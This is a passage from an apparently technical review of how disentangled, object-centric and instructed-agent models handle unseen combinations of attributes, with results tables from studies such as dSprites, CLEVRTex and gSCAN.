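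This does not test the encoder alone, because it was trained together with the decoder, and a poor decoder could have distorted what the encoder learned. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments. In one, they removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true attribute values, so that the target code was perfectly disentangled. The codes for held-out combinations still scattered and shifted towards the codes for familiar combinations.

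In the other, they first trained a complete model on all of dSprites, including squares on the right. They then froze its decoder, attached a new encoder and trained only the encoder, without those squares. The decoder could already draw every combination, so any new mistake had to come from the encoder. Most held-out images still came out wrong.

The encoder and decoder can therefore fail independently. An encoder error alone can explain why a complete model draws an ellipse instead of a square, but correcting it would not be enough to fix the output, since a decoder given perfect codes also failed.

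### Attributes that determine the same pixels

The models in *Lost in Latent Space* reconstructed some hard held-out combinations well. In 3D Shapes, they could reconstruct unseen pairs of floor and wall colours. In MPI3D, they could reconstruct a cylinder or a sphere against a salmon-coloured background, although neither shape had appeared with that background in training. The latent codes for these held-out combinations were in the expected positions.

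Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether two attributes affect the same part of the image. Floor colour and wall colour determine different sets of pixels, so a network can learn each mapping independently. Shape and position jointly determine whether a pixel is black or white, so the network has to learn how the two combine.

The formula for completing the table of coloured shapes makes the same point when applied to whole images. Adding a red floor with a yellow wall to a green floor with a blue wall, and subtracting a green floor with a yellow wall, gives exactly a red floor with a blue wall. For the missing square, the formula gives

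(square on the left) + (ellipse on the right) − (ellipse on the left).

The result has an ellipse on the right and the difference between a square and an ellipse on the left. The VAEs don't necessarily compute this sum, but it shows that adding pictures produces a familiar shape in the requested place when shape and position interact.

The table below compares losses under the two kinds of hold-out for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are similar to VAEs but constrain the overall distribution of codes rather than the code for each image. Losses are comparable only within a dataset.

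| Dataset | Removed from training | Same pixels? | Training → held-out loss, learned c | Training → held-out loss, fixed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares on the right | Yes | 2.3 → 44.9 | 2.0 → 45.1 |
| 3D Shapes | Blue and purple pills | Yes | 5.9 → 214.4 | 7.5 → 224.2 |
| 3D Shapes | Some pairs of floor and wall colours | No | 5.1 → 6.4 | 5.9 → 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders at some arm positions | Yes | 2.1 → 4.6 | 1.6 → 5.2 |
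| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on salmon | No | 2.0 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 2.5 |

The pattern supports the explanation, but the hold-outs also differ in size. In 3D Shapes, they removed half of the object colours for pills but only a quarter of the wall colours for the affected floors, so part of the gap may be due to how much was held out.

The other reservation comes from the study's own tests with circles. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions jointly determine its pixels, so they interact in the same sense as shape and position. Yet when the training data left out only a patch in the middle of the canvas, the loss rose modestly, from 116 to 158, and the model drew circles correctly in the gap. When the data left out a corner, the loss rose from 114 to 4,313. A gap with training examples on every side seems much easier to fill than one at the edge.

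The researchers then added a second shape, so that each image showed either a triangle or a square, and removed one of the shapes from the middle patch. The loss rose from 130 to 268, and the model no longer redrew the missing images correctly.

### Several bumps instead of one

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines the decoder in an even simpler setting, with no encoder that could introduce errors. A network receives x and y coordinates and has to draw a blurred spot, called a bump, at that point of a 28 × 28 image. Each coordinate has its own set of input units, so the code is disentangled by construction.

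The training positions formed a square ring around a large hole. Every x and every y appeared in training, but many pairs did not. The networks failed across most of the hole with every input format tested, including one that represents each coordinate as a small peak along a row of 28 units and one that uses a single unit per coordinate. Near the edge of the hole, some networks correctly drew the part of a bump that overlapped with the training region. Deeper in the hole, the networks drew several bumps at once. Each tended to have either the requested x or the requested y, as if the network had overlaid familiar images that matched one coordinate.

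Liang and colleagues tested this reading directly. They gave the network the requested x together with an average of the codes for all the training values of y, and then did the reverse. If D is the network's output and bars mark the averages, they found that

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

for held-out positions. In other words, the output was roughly one picture for x plus another for y. They also compared the generated images with each other. The similarities resembled those of an idealised look-up rule that treats two positions as similar if they share an x or a y, and as unrelated otherwise.

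A sum of one term for each attribute is also what the kernel theory predicts for a new combination. It can't produce the right image here because a bump is a product. The brightness at pixel (u, v) is

exp(−(u − x)²/2s²) × exp(−(v − y)²/2s²),

where s is the width of the bump. The pixel should be bright only if it matches both coordinates, whereas a sum is also bright where it matches one.

Liang and colleagues measured how much the effects of x and y overlapped in each layer to see what happened to the disentangled input. Their score is 1 when a small change in x and a small change in y push the layer's activity in perpendicular directions, and it falls as the two directions align. The score declined with depth, so later layers partly mixed x and y, which were separate in the input. They attribute this to the need to stretch a simple two-dimensional input into a set of images with a hole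 in the middle.

That explanation is less certain than the superposition result. Fully connected networks failed in a similar way, but they showed roughly the opposite distortion inside the hole. In a side experiment, a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except 160 to 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a faded overlay of the two nearest familiar images, yet its internal codes stayed smooth. Networks can therefore superpose familiar images without much visible distortion in their codes.

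### Drawing each coordinate separately

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the network draw a single bump in the right place. Both lead the network to represent each coordinate as a separate image before combining them.

One approach changes the architecture by giving every value of x and every value of y its own 28 × 28 grid of learned numbers, the same size as the output. Two penalties push each grid towards a simple pattern that a few rows and columns can describe, so that it can't memorise individual positions. Each x grid then comes to resemble a vertical band, and each y grid a horizontal one. The separate grids were not enough on their own, since networks without the penalties had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on held-out ones. With both penalties, the networks drew correct bumps even when the held-out region was a corner.

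The other way changes the data by adding images that show one coordinate at a time, such as a vertical stripe for x = 14, with the y input set to −1 to mark it as absent. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when given both coordinates, including in the corner left out of training. After the researchers added a few ordinary bumps from outside that corner to the training data, the network drew proper bumps inside the corner as well.

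A cross is the sum of two stripes and is brightest where they meet. Later layers only need to keep that point and suppress the arms. The matching score for coloured objects works the same way.

The stripes also reduced the data needed. To place 90 per cent of the coordinates correctly in an N × N image, networks trained only on bumps needed a number of examples that grew roughly as N³. Networks trained on both needed 2N stripes and about 7N bumps, a total that grew only in proportion to N.

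Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and don't claim that their remedies are universal. One obstacle to using them more widely is that many attributes have no equivalent of a stripe. It is easy to draw "x = 14" without choosing a y, but there is no obvious way to draw "square" without a position or "blue" without a shape. Their results may help to explain why Montero and colleagues had more success with circles in a central gap. That experiment used a Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which gives every location in the image its own coordinates, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch how a position in the code relates to a position in the picture. None of these papers compares the two set-ups directly, and the gaps also differed in other ways.

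### Substitution or blending

Montero and colleagues' disentangled models usually erred by drawing one coherent, familiar shape (substitution), while Liang and colleagues' networks erred by overlaying several familiar images (blending).

Disentanglement alone does not determine which error occurs. In the 2021 study, more disentangled models produced familiar shapes instead of blobs, but Liang and colleagues' networks blended images even though their inputs were perfectly disentangled. The type of attribute may matter. Shape takes a few separate values, and choosing the nearest one gives a recognisable picture, whereas position varies continuously, and a hole in the middle of the canvas has many familiar neighbours about equally close. This explanation is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it because they also used different networks and training objectives.

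### Correlated attributes and other milder tests

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to see what happens when two attributes tend to vary together, as foot length and height do in people. The models generally failed to separate the correlated attributes. In one model that scored well, two latent variables each stored a mixture of an object's size and the viewing angle.

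This has a theoretical explanation. A VAE assumes that its latent variables are independent. If each variable tracked one attribute, the model would generate every combination of attributes, including large objects at angles where almost all the training objects are small. It would therefore match the data less well than an entangled model. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true attributes are correlated, a model with independent latent variables that matches the data perfectly cannot be disentangled.

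They nevertheless report, on qualitative evidence, that these models could generalise to combinations outside the training distribution. This fits the finding that success does not depend on disentanglement, but the test was milder, partly because none of the correlated pairs involved shape. The pairs were object size and viewing angle; rotation and horizontal position; the two movements of a robot arm; object colour and size; and object colour and viewing angle.

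Training also made some combinations rare without ruling them out. The probability of a pair of values was proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the pair's distance from the line of perfect correlation, as a fraction of the attribute's range. With the strongest correlation, σ = 0.2, a pair half the range away from the line was about 4 per cent as likely as a pair on it. With the weakest, σ = 0.7, even the most extreme mismatch was 36 per cent as likely. In the hard hold-outs for squares and pills, the excluded combinations had zero probability.

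In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared 17 methods, including disentangled VAEs, ordinary image classifiers adapted to the task and networks pretrained on large photo collections. The models had to read the attribute values from an image, so errors could not come from a decoder drawing the wrong picture. In their test of recombination, the researchers completely excluded a corner of the attribute space from training. For example, a model might see small hearts and large squares in training and then have to recognise large hearts and small squares.

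All 17 methods struggled to learn how the attributes produce an image, and performance dropped further on more realistic images. Encouragingly, when one attribute had a value outside the training range, the models usually predicted a value inside the range for that attribute but still read the others fairly accurately. Schott and colleagues therefore describe the models as quite modular.

This is a partial success, like an ellipse in the position of the missing square, because one attribute is wrong and the rest are right. That may be acceptable in image recognition, but one wrong attribute in a goal can be enough to send an agent to a different object. The finding about values outside the training range concerns extrapolation, so it is weaker evidence about combinations of familiar values.

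### A possible effect on agents

None of these experiments included an agent, so their consequences for goal-conditioned behaviour are a matter of inference. Suppose an agent receives a photograph of its goal and earns more reward the closer the code of its current view is to the code of the photograph:

reward = −‖e(current view) − e(goal image)‖,

where e is the encoder. The decoder plays no part in this reward, so decoder errors would not matter. Encoder errors would.

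If the encoder gave a square on the right exactly the same code as an ellipse on the right, an agent asked to place the square there would earn the maximum reward for placing either shape, because the goal and the result would have the same code in both cases. An agent with more practice at moving ellipses would then have good reason to substitute the familiar ellipse for the requested square.

The scatter that Montero and colleagues observed could even make the reward favor the wrong object. Suppose the part of the code for shape is 0 for squares and 1 for ellipses, and the goal photograph of a square on the right is encoded as 0.9. A slightly different view of the same arrangement might be encoded as 0.6. The correct result would then be 0.3 away from the goal and an ellipse only 0.1 away, so the agent would earn more for the ellipse, and more training on this reward would make it substitute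 the ellipse more reliably.

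## Tests of object-centric representations on new attribute combinations

Disentangled image models may have failed on new combinations because they did not divide the picture into objects. Object-centric models do, and most of them use slot attention, introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020).

### How slot attention works

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one patch and its location. The model also draws a handful of slots at random from a single learned distribution. It then calculates a score Mᵢⱼ for how well patch i matches slot j, and converts the scores into shares:

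Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and one slot's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. If there are two slots and a patch scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 88 per cent of the patch.

Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features of its patches, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The updated slots compete for the patches again. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. After the first round, a slot often still covered parts of several objects, but by the second most slots covered only one.

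The decoder draws each slot k separately, producing a picture xₖ and a mask mₖ that gives the slot's share of every pixel. The masks add up to 1 at each pixel, and the output image is Σₖ mₖ ⊙ xₖ. Training penalises only differences between this image and the original, so it doesn't require object labels.

All slots share the same network weights, so any slot can hold any object, and a model can use more slots after training than it did during training. Locatello and colleagues trained on scenes with at most six objects and found that the model still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten. This tests productivity but doesn't show how slots handle a new pairing of colour and shape.

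### Attributes inside a slot

Slots compete for patches, and a ball's colour and shape come from the same patches, so both end up in the same slot. The update rule doesn't reserve some of the slot's numbers for colour and others for shape. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) argue in *Neural Systematic Binder* that an object with a new combination of attributes will therefore produce an unfamiliar slot instead of a new arrangement of familiar parts.

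Their remedy divides each slot into blocks. Every block has its own recurrent network and memory of learned prototypes, and after each update the model replaces the block's contents with a mixture of those prototypes. Without labels, different blocks came to represent different attributes, and the decoder could draw new combinations of blocks.

Ordinary slots have some internal structure. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *LinSlot* by subtracting the slots of two objects that differ in one attribute, such as a red cube and a blue cube. They did the same for a pair in another scene, such as a red ball and a blue ball. If slots were exactly additive, the two differences would be identical.

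In scenes of simple 3D shapes, the cosine similarity between the two differences was 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes in different attributes. In the more realistic MOVi-C scenes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.10. So "red to blue" has a roughly consistent direction, but even at a cosine of 0.75, two estimates of it are about 40 degrees apart. Gandhi and colleagues still needed a second stage that splits slots into blocks to separate the attributes. Their measurements describe how slots are arranged, and a model with slots this orderly could still mishandle a combination missing from its training data.

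### Reconstructing new combinations

In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra tested a slot attention model on the kind of hard held-out combinations that disentangled models had failed on. They compared it with a Wasserstein autoencoder that has no slots.

On 3D Shapes, the training set excluded all pills in the second half of the colour range. The slot model's reconstruction error was 1.63 on training images and 9.76 on held-out ones, while the standard autoencoder's error rose from 18.66 to 180.34. Reconstructions with an error below 20 tend to look the same as the originals on this dataset, so the slot model reconstructed the held-out images successfully, while the autoencoder's versions were visibly wrong.

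The dSprites result is less clear. The researchers removed hearts at half of their rotations from the training set, rather than the squares on the right that earlier models had turned into ellipses. The slot model's error on held-out images was 3.06, against 14.20 for the standard autoencoder. On training images the errors were 1.50 and 7.10, so both models roughly doubled their error on new combinations, and much of the slot model's advantage came from drawing all images more accurately.

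The slot model's hearts were also visibly flawed. It seemed to recognise the shape and its angle but couldn't draw the hearts properly. An average over all pixels partly hides this because the dip in a heart covers very few pixels.

### The Pentomino test

The researchers suspected that small details of the image caused the trouble with rotation. The dip in a heart at a new angle forms a pattern of pixels that appears in no square or ellipse, so the model would have to generate a feature absent from its training data.

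They built a dataset of pentomino images to test this. A pentomino is five equal squares joined along their edges, and there are twelve such shapes if rotations and mirror images count as the same. All twelve have only straight edges and right angles. Combining them with 5 sizes, 40 rotations and 20 positions along each axis gives 960,000 images.

The training data excluded rotations above 180 degrees for four shapes, named F, P, T and W after the letters they resemble. Other shapes still supplied lines and corners at those angles. T and W look similar to shapes that remained in training, so the model could substitute those shapes for them, while F and P are more distinctive.

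For this test, the researchers replaced slot attention with a simpler single-slot model that separates the figure from the background, because several slots tended to split a pentomino between them. The single-slot model drew the held-out combinations correctly, though its error rose from 1.11 in training to 2.15. The standard autoencoder's error rose from 5.30 to 10.55, and its drawings were clearly wrong, especially at angles far from those in training.

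This supports the explanation based on local features and suggests that the model may not be recombining a shape with a rotation. When the researchers removed three of the twelve shapes from training altogether, the model could still draw them, with an error of 2.63. The drawings got noticeably worse only when six were missing, with an error of 6.37. A model that can draw shapes it has never seen is probably assembling them from lines and corners, and doesn't need a general concept of "T" to do so.

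### Accurate drawings from codes that a classifier cannot read

The researchers then tested whether another network could read the attributes from the learned code. A shape classifier was right for 97.7 per cent of familiar combinations but only 49.9 per cent of held-out ones. Guessing among twelve shapes would be right about 8 per cent of the time. With the standard autoencoder's code, accuracy was lower on both, at 49.0 per cent for familiar combinations and 25.8 per cent for held-out ones.

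The single-slot model had a similar problem with rotation. Its prediction error rose from 0.022 to 0.42, close to the standard autoencoder's 0.48.

The code must contain the shape in some form, because the decoder drew it correctly. Nonlinear classifiers could identify the shape from training images but failed on the new ones, because they had learned to recognise it only in familiar combinations. A linear classifier could not identify the shape reliably even from training images, so the code has no one direction that represents "T" at every angle.

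This result may matter more for agents than the accurate drawings do, because an agent's policy also has to use a code produced by another part of the network. The evidence is thin, though, because each image contained only one object and the researchers used one random seed per test, after preliminary runs had shown little difference between repeated trainings.

### Answering questions about richer scenes

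Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested downstream readers on a larger scale in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* Their networks answered questions about computer-generated scenes with three to six objects, such as what material the small teapot is made of. The scenes came from three visual worlds:

- CLEVRTex has 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, which make 192 kinds of object.
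- Super-CLEVR has 21 types of vehicle that vary in size, material, colour and texture, for a total of 2,688 combinations.
- MOVi-C has 36 household items in 3 sizes, or 108 combinations.

In each world, the researchers reserved a fifth of the combinations for testing. The easy, medium and hard training sets contained 80, 40 and 20 per cent of all combinations. Super-CLEVR was too easy at those levels, so they used 10, 5 and 1 per cent there. Every training set had 40,000 images, and the sets differed only in the variety of objects.

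The hard MOVi-C set contains about 22 combinations, too few to include all 36 items. If any of the missing items appeared in the test, that condition also involved extrapolation.

The comparison started from DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two widely used vision networks pretrained on large image collections. Both produce a "dense" representation, with one vector for each image patch. DINOv2 represents an image with 256 vectors of 384 numbers, and SigLIP2 uses 196 vectors of 768. For the object-centric versions, the researchers trained slot attention to reconstruct these features from 7 slots of 256 numbers. Together, the slots contain about 1/55 as many numbers as DINOv2's dense representation.

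A transformer with either two or five layers then took the image code and the question as input and predicted an answer. To check whether any advantage came simply from a shorter code, the researchers compressed the dense features to seven vectors, using either a learned attention layer or clustering, and expanded the slots to the dense size. They also compared the transformers at equal amounts of computation.

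Two further readers set the lower and upper limits of the accuracy scale. The first received only the question, and the second received the true attributes of every object. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out combinations for the DINOv2 family.

| World and training set | Dense, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Dense, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers | True attributes, 5 layers | Question only, 5 layers |
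|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 | 42.0 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 | 41.8 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 41.4 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 | 45.0 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 | 44.9 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 | 43.9 |
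| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 | 48.7 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 47.8 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 | 48.0 |

With the two-layer reader, slots did better in eight of the nine conditions. They did better in all nine for SigLIP2, by 1.5 to 9.7 percentage points.

Most of this advantage disappeared with the five-layer reader. Dense DINOv2 features scored higher than slots on every easy set, and slots led by at most 0.4 points on the hard sets. With SigLIP2, slots led by 0.9 and 0.7 points on two of the hard sets and trailed by 0.8 on the third. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric representations are superior for harder generalisation. Their results support this well for small readers, but with large ones, slots and dense features perform about equally.

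### When dense encoders caught up

Dense features generally needed a large reader, varied training data and many images to outperform slots. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the reader using dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best accuracy, and three times as much to exceed it by 3.5 points. On the easy MOVi-C set, dense features matched slots only when training used all 40,000 images.

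A short code was not enough by itself. On the easy CLEVRTex set with the large reader, compressing the dense features to seven vectors lowered the score by 6.5 points with the attention layer and 32.6 with clustering, compared with only 2.9 for slots. Seven slots were too few for the best results. With eleven, the object-centric model scored 85.7 per cent, matching the dense features.

The variety of images mattered more than the number. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the more varied easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

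Every representation left a large gap in accuracy between familiar and new combinations. On the hard CLEVRTex set, the large reader's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 55.4 per cent with dense features and from 90.2 to 55.5 per cent with slots. The reader that received the true attributes also dropped, from 99.6 to 76.2 per cent. Perfect perception would therefore not have solved the problem. Similarly, a decoder given perfect attribute values failed to draw missing combinations of shape and position.

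Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The researchers controlled which combinations appeared in their own training images, but DINOv2 and SigLIP2 may have been pretrained on images of similar objects. The slot modules also had extra training on images from each world, which the compute comparison leaves out because it covers only the reader.

### Attributes that interact

The reader with access to the true attributes still had to learn how to use them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* proposes building part of that skill into the network. Its experiments represent each object as, in effect, a table with one row per attribute, so "colour" has the same row for every object. Each table also has a tag that identifies the object.

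The task is the image composition task from the disentanglement studies, with attribute values instead of images. If the query is "colour", the attention layer can subtract the first object's colour row and add the second's, leaving the other rows unchanged.

Three versions of the test each withheld one combination: large objects on the right, squares on the right, or red squares. In some trials one of the inputs had the withheld combination, while in others both inputs were familiar and only the correct answer was new.

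A harder version added a row in which two attributes interact. For shape and colour, it multiplied their values and mixed the products with random weights. For size and position, it added the two codes and rescaled the sum.

The baselines were a one-layer residual network and one layer of ordinary attention with the same number of heads as TPR-Attention (four or eight). Like TPR-Attention, both could copy the first object and then modify it. Over five random seeds, TPR-Attention had the lowest average loss on held-out combinations, including those with interacting attributes. The results are loss curves, which rank the networks but do not show how often each one returned the right object.

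The network also had an easier task than one given pixels. Its input included separate rows for shape and colour as well as the mixed row, whereas an image shows only their joint effect. The researchers suggest that a learned encoder could supply the rows. But in the earlier reconstruction experiments, encoders shifted the codes for held-out combinations towards those of familiar ones, and even a layer that swaps rows perfectly would pass that error on. Each network in the comparison also had only one layer, and the advantage might not hold in deeper networks.

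### From perceiving an object to pursuing it

There is reasonably good evidence that slots help perception, especially when the downstream model that uses them is small or training data are scarce. Whether they make an agent pursue the right goal depends partly on how the agent uses them.

Suppose an agent receives a photograph of a blue ball and compares the ball's slot with the slot of each object in the room. It doesn't need to name the shape, so the slots could be good enough even if no classifier could identify the shape from them, provided that two views of the blue ball produce similar slots and a blue box produces a different one. Accurate reconstructions give some reason for optimism about such an agent, although they don't measure the distances between slots.

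Another agent might pass its slots to a policy trained with reward to fetch blue boxes and red balls. Like the shape classifier whose accuracy halved, that policy is a downstream model that takes slots as input. It could respond to a blue ball's slot as if it were a blue box's, even if a decoder could reconstruct the ball perfectly from the same slot.

Question answering comes closer to following an instruction, because the reader has to find an object from a description. But the accuracy scores don't show why a reader gets an answer wrong. If it calls a small rusty cube "leather", it may be naming the material that small cubes usually had in training, which would be the counterpart of substitution, or it may be guessing.

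The readers were also trained on correct answers to questions about every attribute, so ignoring any attribute would have increased their training error. An agent trained on reward may face no such penalty, even if its slots record every attribute accurately.

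## Instructed agents in simulated worlds

An agent that follows instructions has to find the object described and then act on it. Most controlled tests of such agents on held-out combinations date from 2017 to 2023. The agents were mostly small networks trained from scratch in one simple world, so their success rates do not indicate what current systems can do. The experiments are still useful because the researchers knew exactly which combinations the agents had seen in training.

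### New pairings of verb and object

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained in a 3D world built with Minecraft. Each goal combined one of three verbs (visit, pick up or transform) with one of six objects, and training covered twelve of the eighteen pairs. During training, the agent never picked up a sheep or a horse, transformed a pig or a box, or visited a cat or a "greenbot", but it practised the other two verbs with each of these objects.

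The agent received the verb and the object as two separate codes, so its goal input was perfectly disentangled. It still completed only 34.8 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 99.8 per cent of the familiar ones.

Oh and colleagues then added an "analogy" objective, which trains the goal encoder φ to keep the difference between two verbs the same for every object. For example, it pushes the encoder towards

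φ(pick up, sheep) = φ(pick up, pig) + φ(visit, sheep) − φ(visit, pig).

This is the additive formula for completing a table, applied to goal codes. Two further penalties keep the codes for different goals apart, since the encoder could otherwise satisfy the equation by giving every goal the same code. With the analogy objective, success on held-out pairs rose to 99.5 per cent, and in a grid-world version it rose from 49.6 to 99.6 per cent.

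The objective works by adding knowledge that the rewards do not contain. The researchers decide which analogies hold, and the encoder can learn from an analogy without the agent practising the goals in it. In another of their experiments, the verb "interact with" meant picking up some objects and transforming others, and training never paired it with the cat or the greenbot. The agent could not work out which action each required, and it succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers added analogies restricted to objects of the same group, which provided this information, success rose to 99.7 per cent.

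The rewards also suggest how the unaided agent failed. It earned 1 for finishing a task and lost 0.1 for every step, and episodes were limited to 50 steps. Its average reward of −3.7 on held-out pairs implies that episodes lasted at least 40 steps on average, compared with about 7 on familiar pairs. Most failures must therefore have run to the time limit or close to it. This looks more like incompetence than a quick, confident choice of a familiar goal, but it doesn't rule out substitution, because the agent may have been acting on the wrong objects during those steps.

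Small failure rates on single instructions can add up over a long list. In the grid world, the best version of the agent trained on lists of four instructions and was tested on lists of twenty. It completed 81.3 per cent of the lists made up of familiar instructions and 40.3 per cent of those that included unseen ones. If each instruction failed independently, those figures would correspond to success rates of about 99 and 96 per cent per instruction.

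### Lifting and putting

Hill and colleagues did not use an analogy objective but got much better results on new combinations of verbs and objects. Their agent moved through a simulated 3D room and learned to find 43 everyday objects but to lift only 31 of them. It then lifted the other twelve, mostly vehicles, with near-perfect accuracy. In a harder version, it learned to lift every object in its set and to put about twenty of them on a bed or a tray. It then put ten others in the requested place more than 90 per cent of the time.

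Two differences from the Minecraft agent probably helped. Hill and colleagues used many more objects, which makes it harder for a network to memorise each pair. Lifting was also, as they acknowledge, almost the same process whatever the object's shape, so the verb and the object hardly interacted. Even putting depended only somewhat on shape.

Accuracy fell to 0.63 (± 0.06, five agents) when the agent practised putting only three objects, instead of about twenty, and was tested on seven others. On an equivalent task in a 9 × 9 grid world, accuracy was 0.40 (± 0.14). Both agents had a training accuracy of 0.99, so the grid-world agent had learned the familiar goals equally well.

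Most of the gap came from the agent's point of view. The grid-world agent saw the whole room from above, and its position in the image changed as it moved. When the researchers kept the agent at the centre of a scrolling 5 × 5 view, accuracy rose to 0.60. In a centred view, a bed two squares to the left looks the same wherever the agent stands, so the network does not have to learn how to reach it separately for each part of the room.

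A narrower view also hides objects, which might have forced the agent to remember them more robustly. Hill and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a centred view large enough to always show the whole room. Accuracy was 0.64, which suggests that the effect came from the frame of reference rather than the missing information.

### Colours and shapes

The same researchers held out combinations of red and green with two shapes, a hat and an ice lolly. Average test accuracy was 0.97 in the 3D environment and 0.91 in the grid world. With five agents in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Both scores are well above the 0.75 baseline for an agent that ignores one of the two attributes.

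This is good evidence of recombination, but the hold-out was small. Training included 96 of the 100 possible combinations of ten colours and ten shapes. The agent had seen red and green on the eight other shapes, and the hat and the ice lolly in the eight other colours.

Hill and colleagues also tested whether acting in the world made a difference. They trained a nearly identical network to choose the left or right object from the first frame of an episode. This classifier scored 0.80 on held-out combinations, while an agent that could approach the objects scored 1.00. The classifier's score is close to the 0.75 baseline, so it may have combined the two attributes only some of the time. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which the researchers compare to data augmentation.

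Instructions did not seem to be essential for handling new combinations. In a grid-world task, one agent received the name of the object type to collect, while another had to discover the type from the reward for its first choice. Training included half of the colour–shape combinations. In episodes that did not begin with a wrong choice, the two agents handled new combinations about equally well by the end of training.

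### Learning one attribute at a time

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) studied how long an agent needs to learn held-out combinations. Each room contained four objects, and the instruction named the colour and shape of one. Training used 20 of the 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes. Each colour and each shape appeared once among the five left out.

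The agent reached the target score on familiar combinations after about 67,000 episodes and on held-out ones after about 95,000. A test run when training performance levelled off would therefore have underestimated the agent's later ability to recombine attributes.

Other agents first learned from one-word instructions. "Blue" meant they had to go to a blue object of any shape, and "cube" meant they had to go to a cube of any colour. After this preparation, they needed only 600 episodes to master the familiar pairs and 5,500 to master the held-out ones. However, the preparation took 168,000 episodes, so it increased the total amount of training.

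A harder test showed that more training on pairs alone did not have the same effect. Without further training, the agents had to find the pair of objects that matched an instruction with one colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder". The table gives average rewards for unseen combinations. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the target and lost points for collisions and time-outs.

| Training | Episodes | Average reward |
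|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −36.5 |
| Pairs only | 67,400 | −5.1 |
| Pairs only | 168,600 | −23.2 |
| Single words only | 168,000 | −4.0 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168,600 | 5.6 |

The agents that trained longest on pairs did worse than those that stopped earlier, and they also became worse at following one-word instructions. This suggests that continued training on pairs made their behaviour more specific to two-word goals, although Lin and colleagues trained only three agents per condition.

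One-word instructions resemble the stripes that helped image networks draw a spot at an unfamiliar position, and they are easy to supply for attributes such as colour. An agent told to find anything blue has to respond to colour across different shapes to earn the reward consistently. Training on whole combinations does not require this.

### A score below chance

Hill and colleagues' experiment with the word "not" gives clearer evidence of substitution. The agent had learned to find every object by name but had practised avoiding only some of them.

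After practising negation with six objects, the agent scored 0.40 with new ones. Guessing between the two objects in the room would score 0.50, and ignoring "not" would score 0 because the agent would always go to the named object. An agent would score 0.40 if it ignored "not" in a fifth of the episodes and guessed in the rest. Time-outs do not explain the result, because the agent found the named object more often than the correct one. This suggests that it partly substituted the familiar goal "find a teddy" for its opposite.

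Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects in its negation training. Such a list works perfectly during training but contains none of the test objects. The agent would then have no learned reason to approach the correct object, while the word "teddy" would still lead it to approach the teddy.

With 40 training objects, accuracy on new ones rose to 0.60, and with 100 it reached 0.78. Accuracy on the training instructions fell from 1.00 to 0.91 at the same time, so the network fit familiar cases less closely as it learned a more general rule.

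### Grounded commands in gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which tests several kinds of recombination in one grid world. A network receives a command and a 6 × 6 grid, and outputs the whole sequence of moves. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations, not from reward. The grid encodes each object's colour, shape and size separately, so the network does not have to extract them from pixels.

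Two of the tests concern colour and shape. In one, yellow squares were targets during training, but the commands referred to them only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The test commands included the word "yellow". In the other, red squares appeared in the background during training but were never the target.

Ruis and colleagues tested a standard recurrent network with attention, both alone and with GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) later tested a transformer whose representations of the command and the grid could influence each other at every stage. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which every move was correct.

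| What was new in the test | Standard network | With GECA | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layout of the grid | 97.7 | 87.6 | 99.95 |
| Yellow squares described by colour | 55.0 | 34.9 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
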